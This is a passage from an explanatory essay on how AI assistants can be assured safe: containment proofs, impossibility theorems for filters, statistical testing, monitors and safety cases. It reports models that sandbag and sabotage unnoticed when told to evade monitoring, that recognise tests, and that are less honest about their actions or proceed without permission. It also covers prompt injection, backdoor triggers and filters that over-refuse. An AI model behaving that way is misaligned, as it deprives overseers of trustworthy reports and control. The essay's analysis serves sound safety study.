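With CaMeL in each agent, the success rate of attacks fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent against GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 to 0.4 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the stricter version, no attack succeeded. But none of the 949 attacks worked against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so in this test a company using GPT-5.5 would give up between 13 and 21 percentage points of completed tasks for no measurable gain in protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against judging CaMeL's value from this result, because the test uses a fixed set of attacks. In a large public competition where people could adapt their attacks, some succeeded against every leading model, and a guarantee is most valuable against attackers who adapt.

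Agents also complete fewer tasks under other designs, and the size of the loss depends on the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules on the original AgentDojo. Agents completed 62.5 per cent of harmless tasks under rules based on where data came from, and 33.2 per cent under the FIDES rules. They completed 83.7 per cent with only a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results but gives no guarantee. Involving the user can recover some of the loss. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the agent asks for human approval only when a tool call fails the security check. This helps only if users read the requests before they approve them.

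None of these designs guarantees that the information an agent uses is true. Suppose someone asks an agent to book the best-reviewed hotel in Lisbon, and a hotel owner has posted false reviews. The agent searches, compares and books exactly as planned, but it books the wrong hotel. The false reviews contain no instructions, so there is nothing for CaMeL to block. Similarly, hidden text in the meeting notes can't change who receives the summary, but it can make the summary false.

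The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. Peters-Gill and colleagues' proof assumes that CaMeL's interpreter labels data correctly, but they acknowledge that it can sometimes label data as trusted when the data depends indirectly on untrusted data.

CaMeL protects a plan against outsiders, but its guarantee depends on the model that writes the plan being trustworthy. *Containment Verification* doesn't need that assumption, because its boundary holds whatever the AI tries. In the PocketFlow example, the AI can take four types of action. It may read files only inside a chosen folder and use only approved tools, and it must stop after a fixed number of steps. The software blocks anything else, whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a mistake or a hostile model.

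This guarantee is more useful when the permitted actions are narrow. If the approved tools include one that can run any command on the computer, the proof still holds but excludes almost nothing. The proof also doesn't cover an agent that finds a route to the internet around the verified software. Someone also has to write a complete policy. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes tests in which the researchers injected malicious tool calls directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. Eighteen attacks succeeded despite enforcement, four of them because the policy was incomplete.

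*Containment Verification* explicitly excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation, because the containment software never interprets what the AI's text means. Containment can therefore apply to any conversation without making its content safer. For example, an assistant with no tools can't delete a file or spend money, so it meets a policy against both without any proof, whether it is writing a poem or giving dangerous medical advice.

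Boundaries do matter to people who give an assistant access to their accounts. If the woman who is thinking of resigning connects her assistant to her email, a verified boundary could guarantee that it never sends a message to her employer unless she presses a button to confirm it. The assistant could not resign on her behalf without that confirmation, though it could still persuade her to press the button.

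## Is the rest out of reach for good, or only for now?

Nobody can currently prove that an assistant's advice is acceptable, and people who call this gap permanent may mean one of three things. They may mean that such a proof is impossible in principle, whatever anyone discovers or builds. They may mean that it is impossible until somebody can model people far better, much as useful forecasts of next week's weather had to wait for better models of the atmosphere. Or they may mean that a proof is possible but will always cost more than it is worth. A café could commission a proof that the program behind its opening-hours page is correct, but fixing occasional mistakes is cheaper.

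If a proof is impossible in principle, researchers should stop looking for one. If it depends on better models of people, they should improve those models, and if it is only too expensive, they can wait for costs to fall. Several of the proposed barriers are theorems, but most of these rule out something much narrower than verified conversation, so they don't show that it is impossible in principle.

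### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the best known of these theorems in his 1951 dissertation. It is about semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does, such as never printing the word *fire*, and not on how it is written, such as having fewer than 100 lines. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

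The proof builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for "never prints *fire*". Take any program A and any input, and write a new program that first runs A on that input without showing the output, and then prints *fire*. The new program prints *fire* exactly when A stops. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops on any input, which Turing showed is impossible. So the perfect checker cannot exist, and similar arguments work for other properties.

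Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They define an AI as aligned if a judge, a program that takes the AI's input and output and returns true or false, returns true for every input. No verifier can decide this for every AI. They illustrate the reason with an AI that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the AI's own code. The AI misbehaves if the verifier calls it aligned and behaves well if the verifier calls it misaligned, so the verdict is always wrong.

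Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that can take any program as input, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. It doesn't rule out a checker that gives up any one of these. A proof checker, for instance, approves only programs that come with a valid proof, so it rejects some safe ones. The theorem applies to the kinds of program that AI models now verify in Dafny, but the models could still prove them correct because they wrote each program together with its proof. Melo and colleagues similarly propose starting with a few models and operations that are proven to be aligned, and combining them in ways that preserve the property. This gives an unlimited supply of provably aligned systems, though it may not include the system that a company has already trained.

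*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a different conclusion from the same mathematics, that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But people can prove one fact about a system without being able to predict everything it does. For example, nobody can say in general what an unknown program will compute, but if a computer cuts off every program after ten seconds, its owner can prove that none runs for eleven.

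Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation and always stops, so a checker could in principle try every input. There are 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits, so a message of 100 characters, which takes about 800 bits, could be any of roughly 7 × 10^240 messages. Melo and colleagues suggest that about 2^80 inputs would still be manageable, which covers messages of only ten characters. The barrier for real machines is therefore the amount of computation, and checking every 100-character message would take more than any foreseeable computer could do.

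Melo and colleagues also describe a much easier method: run the judge on every reply before the user sees it, and if the judge rejects the reply, send a stock reply that the judge accepts. The combined system then provably never sends anything the judge rejects, whatever the neural network does, provided that the network and the judge both always stop. An agent that calls a model repeatedly might never stop, so it also needs a limit on the number of steps. This proof is easy, and it would work for career advice as well as for code. The remaining difficulty, as they acknowledge, is that somebody has to define the judge. The stock reply can also be a problem, because "I can't help with that" may not be acceptable to a person who has just described chest pain.

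### Filters

Companies already use imperfect judges, in that they run filters that block prompts and replies that look harmful. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines how good such filters could ever be. It defines censorship as a function that leaves permissible texts unchanged and replaces any other text with a permissible one, such as a refusal. The rules for what is permissible can be syntactic, such as a ban on certain words, which software can enforce by searching for them. They can also be semantic, such as a ban on explaining how to commit tax fraud, and then the filter has to understand what the text means.

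Glukhov and colleagues argue that semantic censorship is undecidable, because a text may contain a program and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for determining what programs do. They admit that the theorem does not technically cover prompts and replies of limited length, so they add an argument that does. It relies on the principle that a harmful text is still harmful when encoded, if the reader knows the code. If a model can follow any instructions for encoding its replies, any innocent-looking reply might be a harmful one in code. A filter that does not know which code the reader is using must therefore either allow everything or forbid everything.

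This is valid, but it allows for codes that nobody could use in practice. One such code would turn a particular harmful text into a soup recipe, but whoever devised it would already need to have the text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker usually doesn't know the reply in advance and would have to use a general method such as encryption. Ordinary encryption produces gibberish, which a filter could block.

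Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that blocking gibberish is not always enough. They consider a filter that screens prompts to a powerful, untrusted language model. The filter's developers can send the model test prompts but cannot look inside it. The filter must run much faster than the model and let through nearly all innocent prompts. They prove that for any source that can produce a great many different innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of producing harmful prompts for it that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that take little time to write but a set amount of computing to open, so the model has time to open them and the filter does not.

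Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for replies. For any language model, there is a second model that runs at about the same speed, and a definition of harm under which the second model's replies are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them apart from the first model's. This holds even for filters that compute for longer than the model itself. They construct the definition of harm as part of the proof, and they note that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. They have subtler cases in mind, such as a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain kinds of client to cut costs.

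Both theorems show that some models defeat every outside filter, but not that any assistant on the market does. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that security flaws that once seemed just as contrived have caused real damage, as in the 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which thieves took more than 60 million dollars. That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone for a model that might be hostile, even when the filter is another AI, as in Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic guardrail. But the theorems do not apply to developers who can inspect the model's internal workings, and the theorem about prompts does not apply to filters as powerful as the model.

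They are also less of a problem for guaranteed-safe AI than they seem. A gatekeeper that blocks everything without a proof doesn't have to recognize harmful outputs, so disguising them doesn't help them get through. The theorems don't apply to it because it isn't required to let innocent material through, and it would therefore block nearly all poems and advice. The theorem on prompts doesn't apply to a fixed menu of prompts either, because it assumes a source with many different ones. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a filter can be reliable if it passes only texts from an approved list, but that this makes it much less useful. If cryptographers are right about time-lock puzzles, nobody will ever build a fast outside filter that makes open conversation safe with an arbitrary untrusted model. This limit is permanent, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a model that people had built to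 be trustworthy.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove another impossibility theorem in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They show that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Here, a system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted by a group of people if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

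Suppose system A judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan use A to construct a program, G, that takes a program P and a log as input. G checks whether the log is a genuine record of A concluding that P always stops. If it is, G runs P on G's own input and returns a different answer from P's. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs only programs that A has found to stop. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G always stops. But A itself can never establish this. If it did, somebody could give G its own code and the log of A's result as input. G would then have to return something different from what it returns, which is impossible.

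The result extends to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, as long as A itself always stops and never enters such a state. It also has a version with a time limit, in which people have a short proof but A needs almost the whole time allowed. Allowing A to give probabilities instead of verdicts does not help much. If its stated probabilities may be off by up to 25 percentage points, there is still a program that stops at least 99 per cent of the time but on which A must always decline to answer.

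This does little harm to provable safety. A verifier that gives no verdict on a few programs built to refer to it is still accurate about everything else, and a cautious engineer would not deploy those programs. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their result concerns the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The humans' advantage is also fragile, because their proof about G depends on the assumption that A can be trusted.

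These theorems don't explain why advice is harder to verify than code, because they apply to programs at least as directly as to conversations, and people verify programs every day. Code is easier to verify because somebody can write down what a program should do.

### The missing specification

An essay on careers in formal verification distinguishes three possible futures for safety specifications. Safety is formally specifiable if somebody writes down what safe behaviour is in a form a computer can check, informally specifiable if people can write it down but not in a form a computer can use, and unspecifiable if nobody ever manages to write it down. The author suspects that better tools could move many cases from informal to formal, and that "informal" often just means that the formal version would take far too much work. In these cases the barrier is the amount of work, and only unspecifiable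 safety would be out of reach for good.

Conversations involve all three. A rule that a reply must quote the current price of a train ticket is formal. A tutor's rule not to give the answer before the pupil has tried is informal, since any teacher can recognize a violation but nobody has an exact definition of "tried". A possible example of unspecifiable safety comes from a commenter who challenged Dalrymple to specify influence that may radically change a person's ideas without driving that person insane. Good teachers and good novels change people's ideas, so the specification has to permit a lot of influence.

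The obvious rules for separating manipulation from acceptable influence all fail. A limit on how much a person may change would forbid the best teaching along with the worst manipulation. A test of whether the person approves afterwards would allow a successful cult, because the cult also changes what its members approve of. Asking for approval beforehand fails too, because people cannot judge ideas they have not met. A rule that every statement must be true would still let an assistant mislead people by choosing what to leave out.

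A more promising test is whether the person would approve if they knew everything the assistant had done and why. But that better-informed person does not exist, so nobody could observe whether a verifier had predicted their approval correctly. Better models of people would not fully solve this, because people would still have to choose which imaginary version of the person counts.

People could let the machine learn the specification instead of writing it themselves. Stuart Russell has proposed AI that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. He hopes for a theorem that such a machine will, with very high probability, do nearly as much good for people as any machine with the same capabilities could. The owner's reactions are a reasonable guide for a robot that tidies a kitchen. But an assistant that talks to people also changes the behaviour it is learning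 from, so it could satisfy people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Another response is to require that a reply be acceptable under every plausible definition of harm. Suppose there are 20 definitions and each rules out a tenth of all replies. If they did so independently, only 12 per cent of replies would pass. Real definitions overlap, so more would pass, but these would tend to be the blandest. The commenter who feared paralysis thought this kind of caution might instead keep the world on whichever path counts as least harmful under the definitions. Dalrymple suggested limiting the period the specification covers to reduce the damage. The commenter asked whether this would also remove the guarantee for anything later, which is when much of the effect of career or health advice appears.

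Ammann doubts that anyone can write a perfect specification for a chatbot. Even with one, a safety guarantee would need a model of how words affect the reader. This part of the barrier is scientific, and advances in psychology may help, but nobody yet has a model that reliably separates safe replies from harmful ones in an ordinary conversation. Such a model would also be dangerous, because anyone who could use it to prove a reply harmless could use it to search for harmful ones.

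No theorem shows that acceptable influence is impossible to specify, but nobody has found a specification, and the natural attempts fail for reasons that more computing power would not fix. Although this evidence is weaker than a proof, it makes a complete guarantee for open conversation the guarantee most likely to stay out of reach permanently. Partial specifications are possible. A bank can require its assistant to state every fee before a customer signs, and a machine can check that even if nobody has settled what good advice is.

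### Too expensive to be worth it

For many other uses, a guarantee is possible, but it is unclear whether anyone would pay for it. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, wrote in 1995 that he and his colleagues had been wrong to expect programmers to welcome their techniques. Programs had grown well beyond what the techniques could handle, and he found that failures nearly always came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. AI is reducing the cost of proofs, but poor analysis of requirements is still a problem.

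The money and time a guarantee takes per use depend mainly on how often people can reuse its specification. If a bank spends £50,000 on specifying what its mortgage assistant may say and the assistant has a million conversations, the specification costs 5p per conversation. Someone who wants a single email to a landlord may need five minutes to check the draft but 20 minutes to specify what would make it acceptable. Cheaper proofs would not help, because the user would still have to write the specification. One-off requests with little at stake will therefore probably never have a full guarantee, even where one is possible.

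### World models inside AI

The most direct challenge to the claim that nobody can model open-ended situations is *General agents contain world models* (2025). Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must already have learned a model of its environment, and they give a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's choices. If this applied to an assistant that was good at helping people, the assistant would already contain the missing model of people.

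The environment has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action moves the agent from one state to another. The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Two numbers describe its competence, the greatest number of steps *n* in the goals it can handle and its failure rate δ. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

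The procedure is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, a robot might have to choose between making a stiff door open on at least six of ten pushes and making it open on fewer than six. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice is evidence of how likely the door is to open. Repeating the choice with different thresholds narrows the estimate. If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

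For an agent that always does as well as the best possible one, and an event with a 50% chance, the error is at most 10 percentage points if *n* is 51 and 1 point if *n* is 5,001. Conversations in complete ChatGPT histories average six turns. If each turn counted as a step, six-step goals would limit the error only to about 32 points.

The estimate is worst for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand and *n* is 51, the error can be more than six times that probability. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may not need to learn some unlikely transitions at all, unless it is both perfect and able to pursue endlessly long goals. Safety guarantees often depend on unlikely transitions, such as the small chance that a reply pushes a vulnerable person towards self-harm.

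The theorem does not hold for agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. An assistant whose training rewards only how much people like its next reply may be more like such an agent than like a planner. If so, it need not contain any model of how the user's life will go.

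The other assumptions also fit conversation poorly. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to reach any state from any other and see the whole state. An assistant cannot see a person's state of mind, and someone who has heard an argument cannot go back to never having heard it. Somebody would also need to know δ, which would mean testing the assistant against the best possible agent on goals in people's lives. An AI that deliberately did badly on some of these goals would produce a false model.

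Still, the theorem weakens the common pessimistic view that nobody will ever have a useful predictive model of people. If AI becomes reliably good at guiding people towards distant goals, it will probably contain such a model. It would not contain a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, because the extracted model would only predict what will happen.

### Help with specifications, and checking for consistency

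Ammann wants AI to help people write the specifications too. Her plan for ARIA includes tools that would help people put their goals into words, even when their knowledge is partial or tacit, and would then translate these goals into formal statements. Other tools would look for hidden assumptions and odd cases that the specification handles badly. For an ordinary program, such as the one that removes duplicate photos, this could work well, because the owner can answer the tools' questions at once.

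Such tools could turn many informal specifications into formal ones, and they need less of users' attention if they ask only the few questions that matter. They are less suitable for advice, because drawing out a person's goals is itself an open conversation with an AI. If an assistant asks the woman who is thinking of resigning whether she would regret staying, the question may change what she wants. The specification would then include the influence it was supposed to limit. She could write down her goals before talking to the assistant, but then it couldn't help her work out what they are.

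Ammann also wants to settle disputed specifications through deliberation and methods for combining people's preferences. This suits decisions a group has to make together, such as how much risk of a power cut a region will accept, but in a private conversation there is often nobody to bargain with. A vote among strangers could set minimum rules for everyone, but it would not establish what kind of persuasion one person should accept.

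The consistency checks that she suggests for uncertain sciences could cover more of conversation than guarantees about effects could, because they need no model of the listener. An assistant might tell the woman on Monday that her savings will last twelve months, then on Thursday recommend a course that leaves her without pay for fifteen months. A program could detect the conflict once a language model had translated both statements into arithmetic, though nobody would have proved the translation correct.

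Consistency is a weak requirement for advice, however. One adviser could tell her to stay and another could tell her to leave, and both could be consistent. An assistant that flattered her in the same way on both days would also meet this requirement.

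## What assurance can uses without a proof have?

When the woman who is thinking of resigning asks an assistant for advice, she has no proof that the reply will be safe. She depends on what the company does before and after releasing the model. Companies train models to follow written principles, test them, filter their inputs and outputs, and monitor their use. Some now also write a structured argument that the result is safe enough. These measures provide evidence of safety, but they can't show that a given failure will never happen, whatever the user types.

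### Training towards stated values

Training of this kind starts with a document describing how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. The company then rewards replies that fit the document, often using another model to judge them. This changes what the model tends to do, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will reply to a new message. The company can therefore claim only that the model tends to follow the document, and it has to measure how consistently the model does so.

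Most published measurements compare a model with an older one. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on tasks like these, but it sets no limit on how badly Astra might behave elsewhere.

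Progress on one model also does not necessarily carry over to the next. Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI dropped its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A new model can also improve in some areas and get worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that long conversations about biological weapons went better than with Opus 5, while those about surveillance and influence operations went worse.

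In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and at that stage it relies heavily on isolating the models from the internet. Once a model is on sale, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment.

### A million clean tests

Suppose each conversation has the same small probability *p* of a serious failure, and testers see none in *n* independent conversations. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5 per cent is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

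A million tests without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a million. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, so if each had one conversation, there could still be about 3,000 failures. The true rate could be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion conversations would take three billion clean tests. A single failure in the first million would raise the limit from 3 to about 4.7 in a million.

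Testing also depends on someone noticing the failures. If the testers or their software recognize only half of them, a million tests with no recorded failures give an upper limit of six in a million on the failure rate. For advice about resigning from a job, the share they recognize may be close to zero, because the harm appears long after the test has ended.

The calculation also requires the tests to be drawn independently from the conversations people will have. Testers often write a scenario and then vary it. If a million tests consist of 1,000 scenarios in 1,000 wordings each, and all wordings of a scenario succeed or fail together, the million tests count as only 1,000. The limit is then three in a thousand, or three million failures in a billion conversations.

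Adversaries break the assumption more thoroughly, since they don't choose their messages at random. If one message in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards, a million random tests would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. But if somebody finds it by searching and posts it on a forum, and 10,000 people copy it, the model fails 10,000 times. The test results would still be accurate for ordinary users, but they wouldn't apply to the people copying the message. Dalrymple and colleagues add a more extreme case, in which someone has planted a backdoor in the model, with a hidden trigger that testers can't feasibly find without knowing what it is.

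A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Its clean record would then be evidence only of how it behaves when tested, and more tests of the same kind would not help. In its September guidelines for training, OpenAI asks developers to measure how often models recognize tests and to set levels at which they must stop.

Use changes even without an adversary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. Staff saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. This improved the tests, but only for failures that had already happened. Conformal prediction, the statistical filter for factual claims, has the same weakness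 when the questions change.

Bad test results are more conclusive than good ones. Evaluators can conclude from them that a model is unsafe without a theory of how it will be used, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of such results.

### Filters and monitors

Output classifiers, the filters that block harmful-looking replies, offer assurance in the form of a detection rate measured on collected examples of harm. Developers can raise that rate by blocking more, but the filters then refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic has chosen to do this for now with Opus 5.5's cybersecurity filters while it works on false alarms. It also reports that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that opens up the worst uses. The value of that finding depends on how hard and how cleverly people searched.

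A monitor flags conversations for later review without changing the reply. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system, running since June 2026, in which Claude assesses each conversation for safety immediately after replying. With Claude Fable 5, the system caught 78 per cent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. The reported false-alarm rate was 1 per cent.

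Suppose that false-alarm rate holds for all harmless conversations, and that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million conversations, the system would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about one flag in 130 would be correct. It would still be useful as a first filter before a check that needs more resources. However, the 78 per cent detection rate measures agreement with another classifier, so harm that both miss does not lower it.

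Companies combine such safeguards so that one can catch what another lets through. Two filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss one in a million, but only if their failures are independent, as with Dalrymple's groups of 20 AIs. A user who gets past one filter by pretending to be a nurse may well get past the other.

Many monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers or acts, but this has become less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls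 the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide, and says it saw no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also judges Astra better aligned overall than Sol. But the concealment findings complicate that comparison, because the number of flags a model receives depends on both how often it misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. Half as many flags could mean half as much misbehaviour, or the same amount noticed half as often. The concealment tests do not show that the monitor notices less, but they make this harder to rule out wherever a monitor depends on written reasoning.

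On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want the criteria for the first level to centre on whether people can still monitor the model. They left open who would enforce the levels. They also say that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Reece, *Today's AI safety posts*, 2026).

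### Safety cases

A safety case brings such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts from a main claim, such as "this model will not help anyone build a biological weapon", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. A proof can be part of that evidence, but no program can check the whole argument, so people have to judge whether the smaller claims are true and whether together they establish the larger one.

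OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

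The guidelines ask for evidence on how developers train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. For example, automatic graders should not see the model's reasoning, since rewarding innocent-looking reasoning may teach the model to hide the rest. If nobody responds to a priority alarm in time, the run should pause automatically. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review works. A team member who did not write the case writes a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. These reviewers do the job that the proof checker does in guaranteed-safe AI, and they work for the company that wants to train the model.

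The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only this training stage, not deployment. A model could have an excellent safety case under them even if nobody has argued that it gives sound advice. By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process, along with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

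Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a complete argument. It divides the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models into eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company doesn't know about. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and a direct assessment of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

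Whether that is justified depends on how independent the four are. If each would overlook a hidden misalignment one time in three, and they failed independently, all four would overlook it one time in 81. If they failed for a common reason, such as the model knowing when people were examining it, the figure would stay at one in three. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. Another of its eight claims is that its list of threats is sufficient. That claim has the same function as the world model in a proof, since the rest of the argument does not cover anything missing from the list.

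A company's risk estimate can change with events. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and for the newer Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with the latest rating but complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by "vibes", without having stated which results would have changed its mind. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, an independent group that tests AI models, has also questioned the method behind the company's risk reporting while agreeing that the risk is low.

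"Low" is a verbal judgment, so nobody can multiply it by the number of conversations. It also refers only to catastrophe, so Anthropic could be right in all eight claims even if its assistant gave thousands of people poor advice about their jobs.

### Bengio's cautious estimator

Yoshua Bengio proposes something between this kind of judgment and a proof. He wants to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop it. One use would be as a guardrail for other AI. It would estimate the probability that each output an assistant proposes causes harm, and block the output if the estimate is above a threshold.

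The obvious way to estimate risk, averaging over every theory that might be true, can make a dangerous answer look safe. Suppose a patient asks whether she can combine two medicines. A theory with 90 per cent probability puts the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent, and a rival theory with 10 per cent probability puts it at 5 per cent. The average is about 0.6 per cent, which is below a limit of 1 per cent. But if the rival theory is true, combining them exposes her to five times the permitted risk.

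In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Their system begins with a list of theories about the world and gives each a prior, its probability before any evidence. As data arrives, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the true theory has prior *w*, and δ is a small chosen probability of being wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's updated probability never falls below δ*w*, however much data arrives.

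The reason is that evidence rarely misleads by a large factor. The true theory's probability falls below its starting value only when the list as a whole predicts the data better than the true theory does. The ratio of the probability the list gives the data to the probability the true theory gives it starts at 1 and, if the data comes from the true theory, cannot rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

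The guardrail can then take every theory whose probability is at least δ*w* and calculate how likely harm is under each. The highest of these probabilities is an upper limit on the true risk, with confidence 1 − δ. If *w* is one in a thousand and δ is 5 per cent, this includes every theory with a probability of at least one in 20,000, and there could be as many as 20,000 of them. A single theory that predicts a high risk of harm is enough to block an output.

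This form of the bound doesn't require the future to resemble the past. Bengio and colleagues also give a less pessimistic bound for observations that are independent draws from an unchanging source. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. From then on, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, and that theory's prediction will be at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed.

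Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a probability above zero and that the system calculates its probabilities exactly. A neural network would only approximate them, and the theorem does not limit its errors. Someone must choose *w* without knowing which theory is true, and must also define harm, as in any safety specification. Even then, the limit applies to each output separately, so a threshold of one in 1,000 would allow up to 1,000 expected cases of harm in a million conversations.

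The method could cover ordinary conversation in the sense that it would produce a number for any reply without anyone writing a world model by hand. The number's usefulness would depend on the data. Where harm shows up quickly and often, as when someone combines two common medicines, evidence can eliminate theories that overestimate or underestimate the risk. But the outcome of advice about resigning appears years later and never reaches the chat log. Two theories that predict the same conversations but different outcomes for the user will keep their relative probabilities for ever, since no observation favours either. The more pessimistic theory remains plausible, so the guardrail either blocks every reply, including a refusal to advise, or uses a threshold so high that it blocks almost nothing.

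Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI does not require outright proof, so it would probably include a working version whose estimates converged as computation increased.

### Is the wrong proof any better?

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned, argues that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, and that releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). He wants laboratories to run like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe.

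Dalrymple and colleagues draw a similar lesson from bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison favours theory over trial and error, but that theory relied on laws that hold for steel in every bridge and that engineers could test on a single beam. Nobody has equivalent laws for how a sentence affects a reader.

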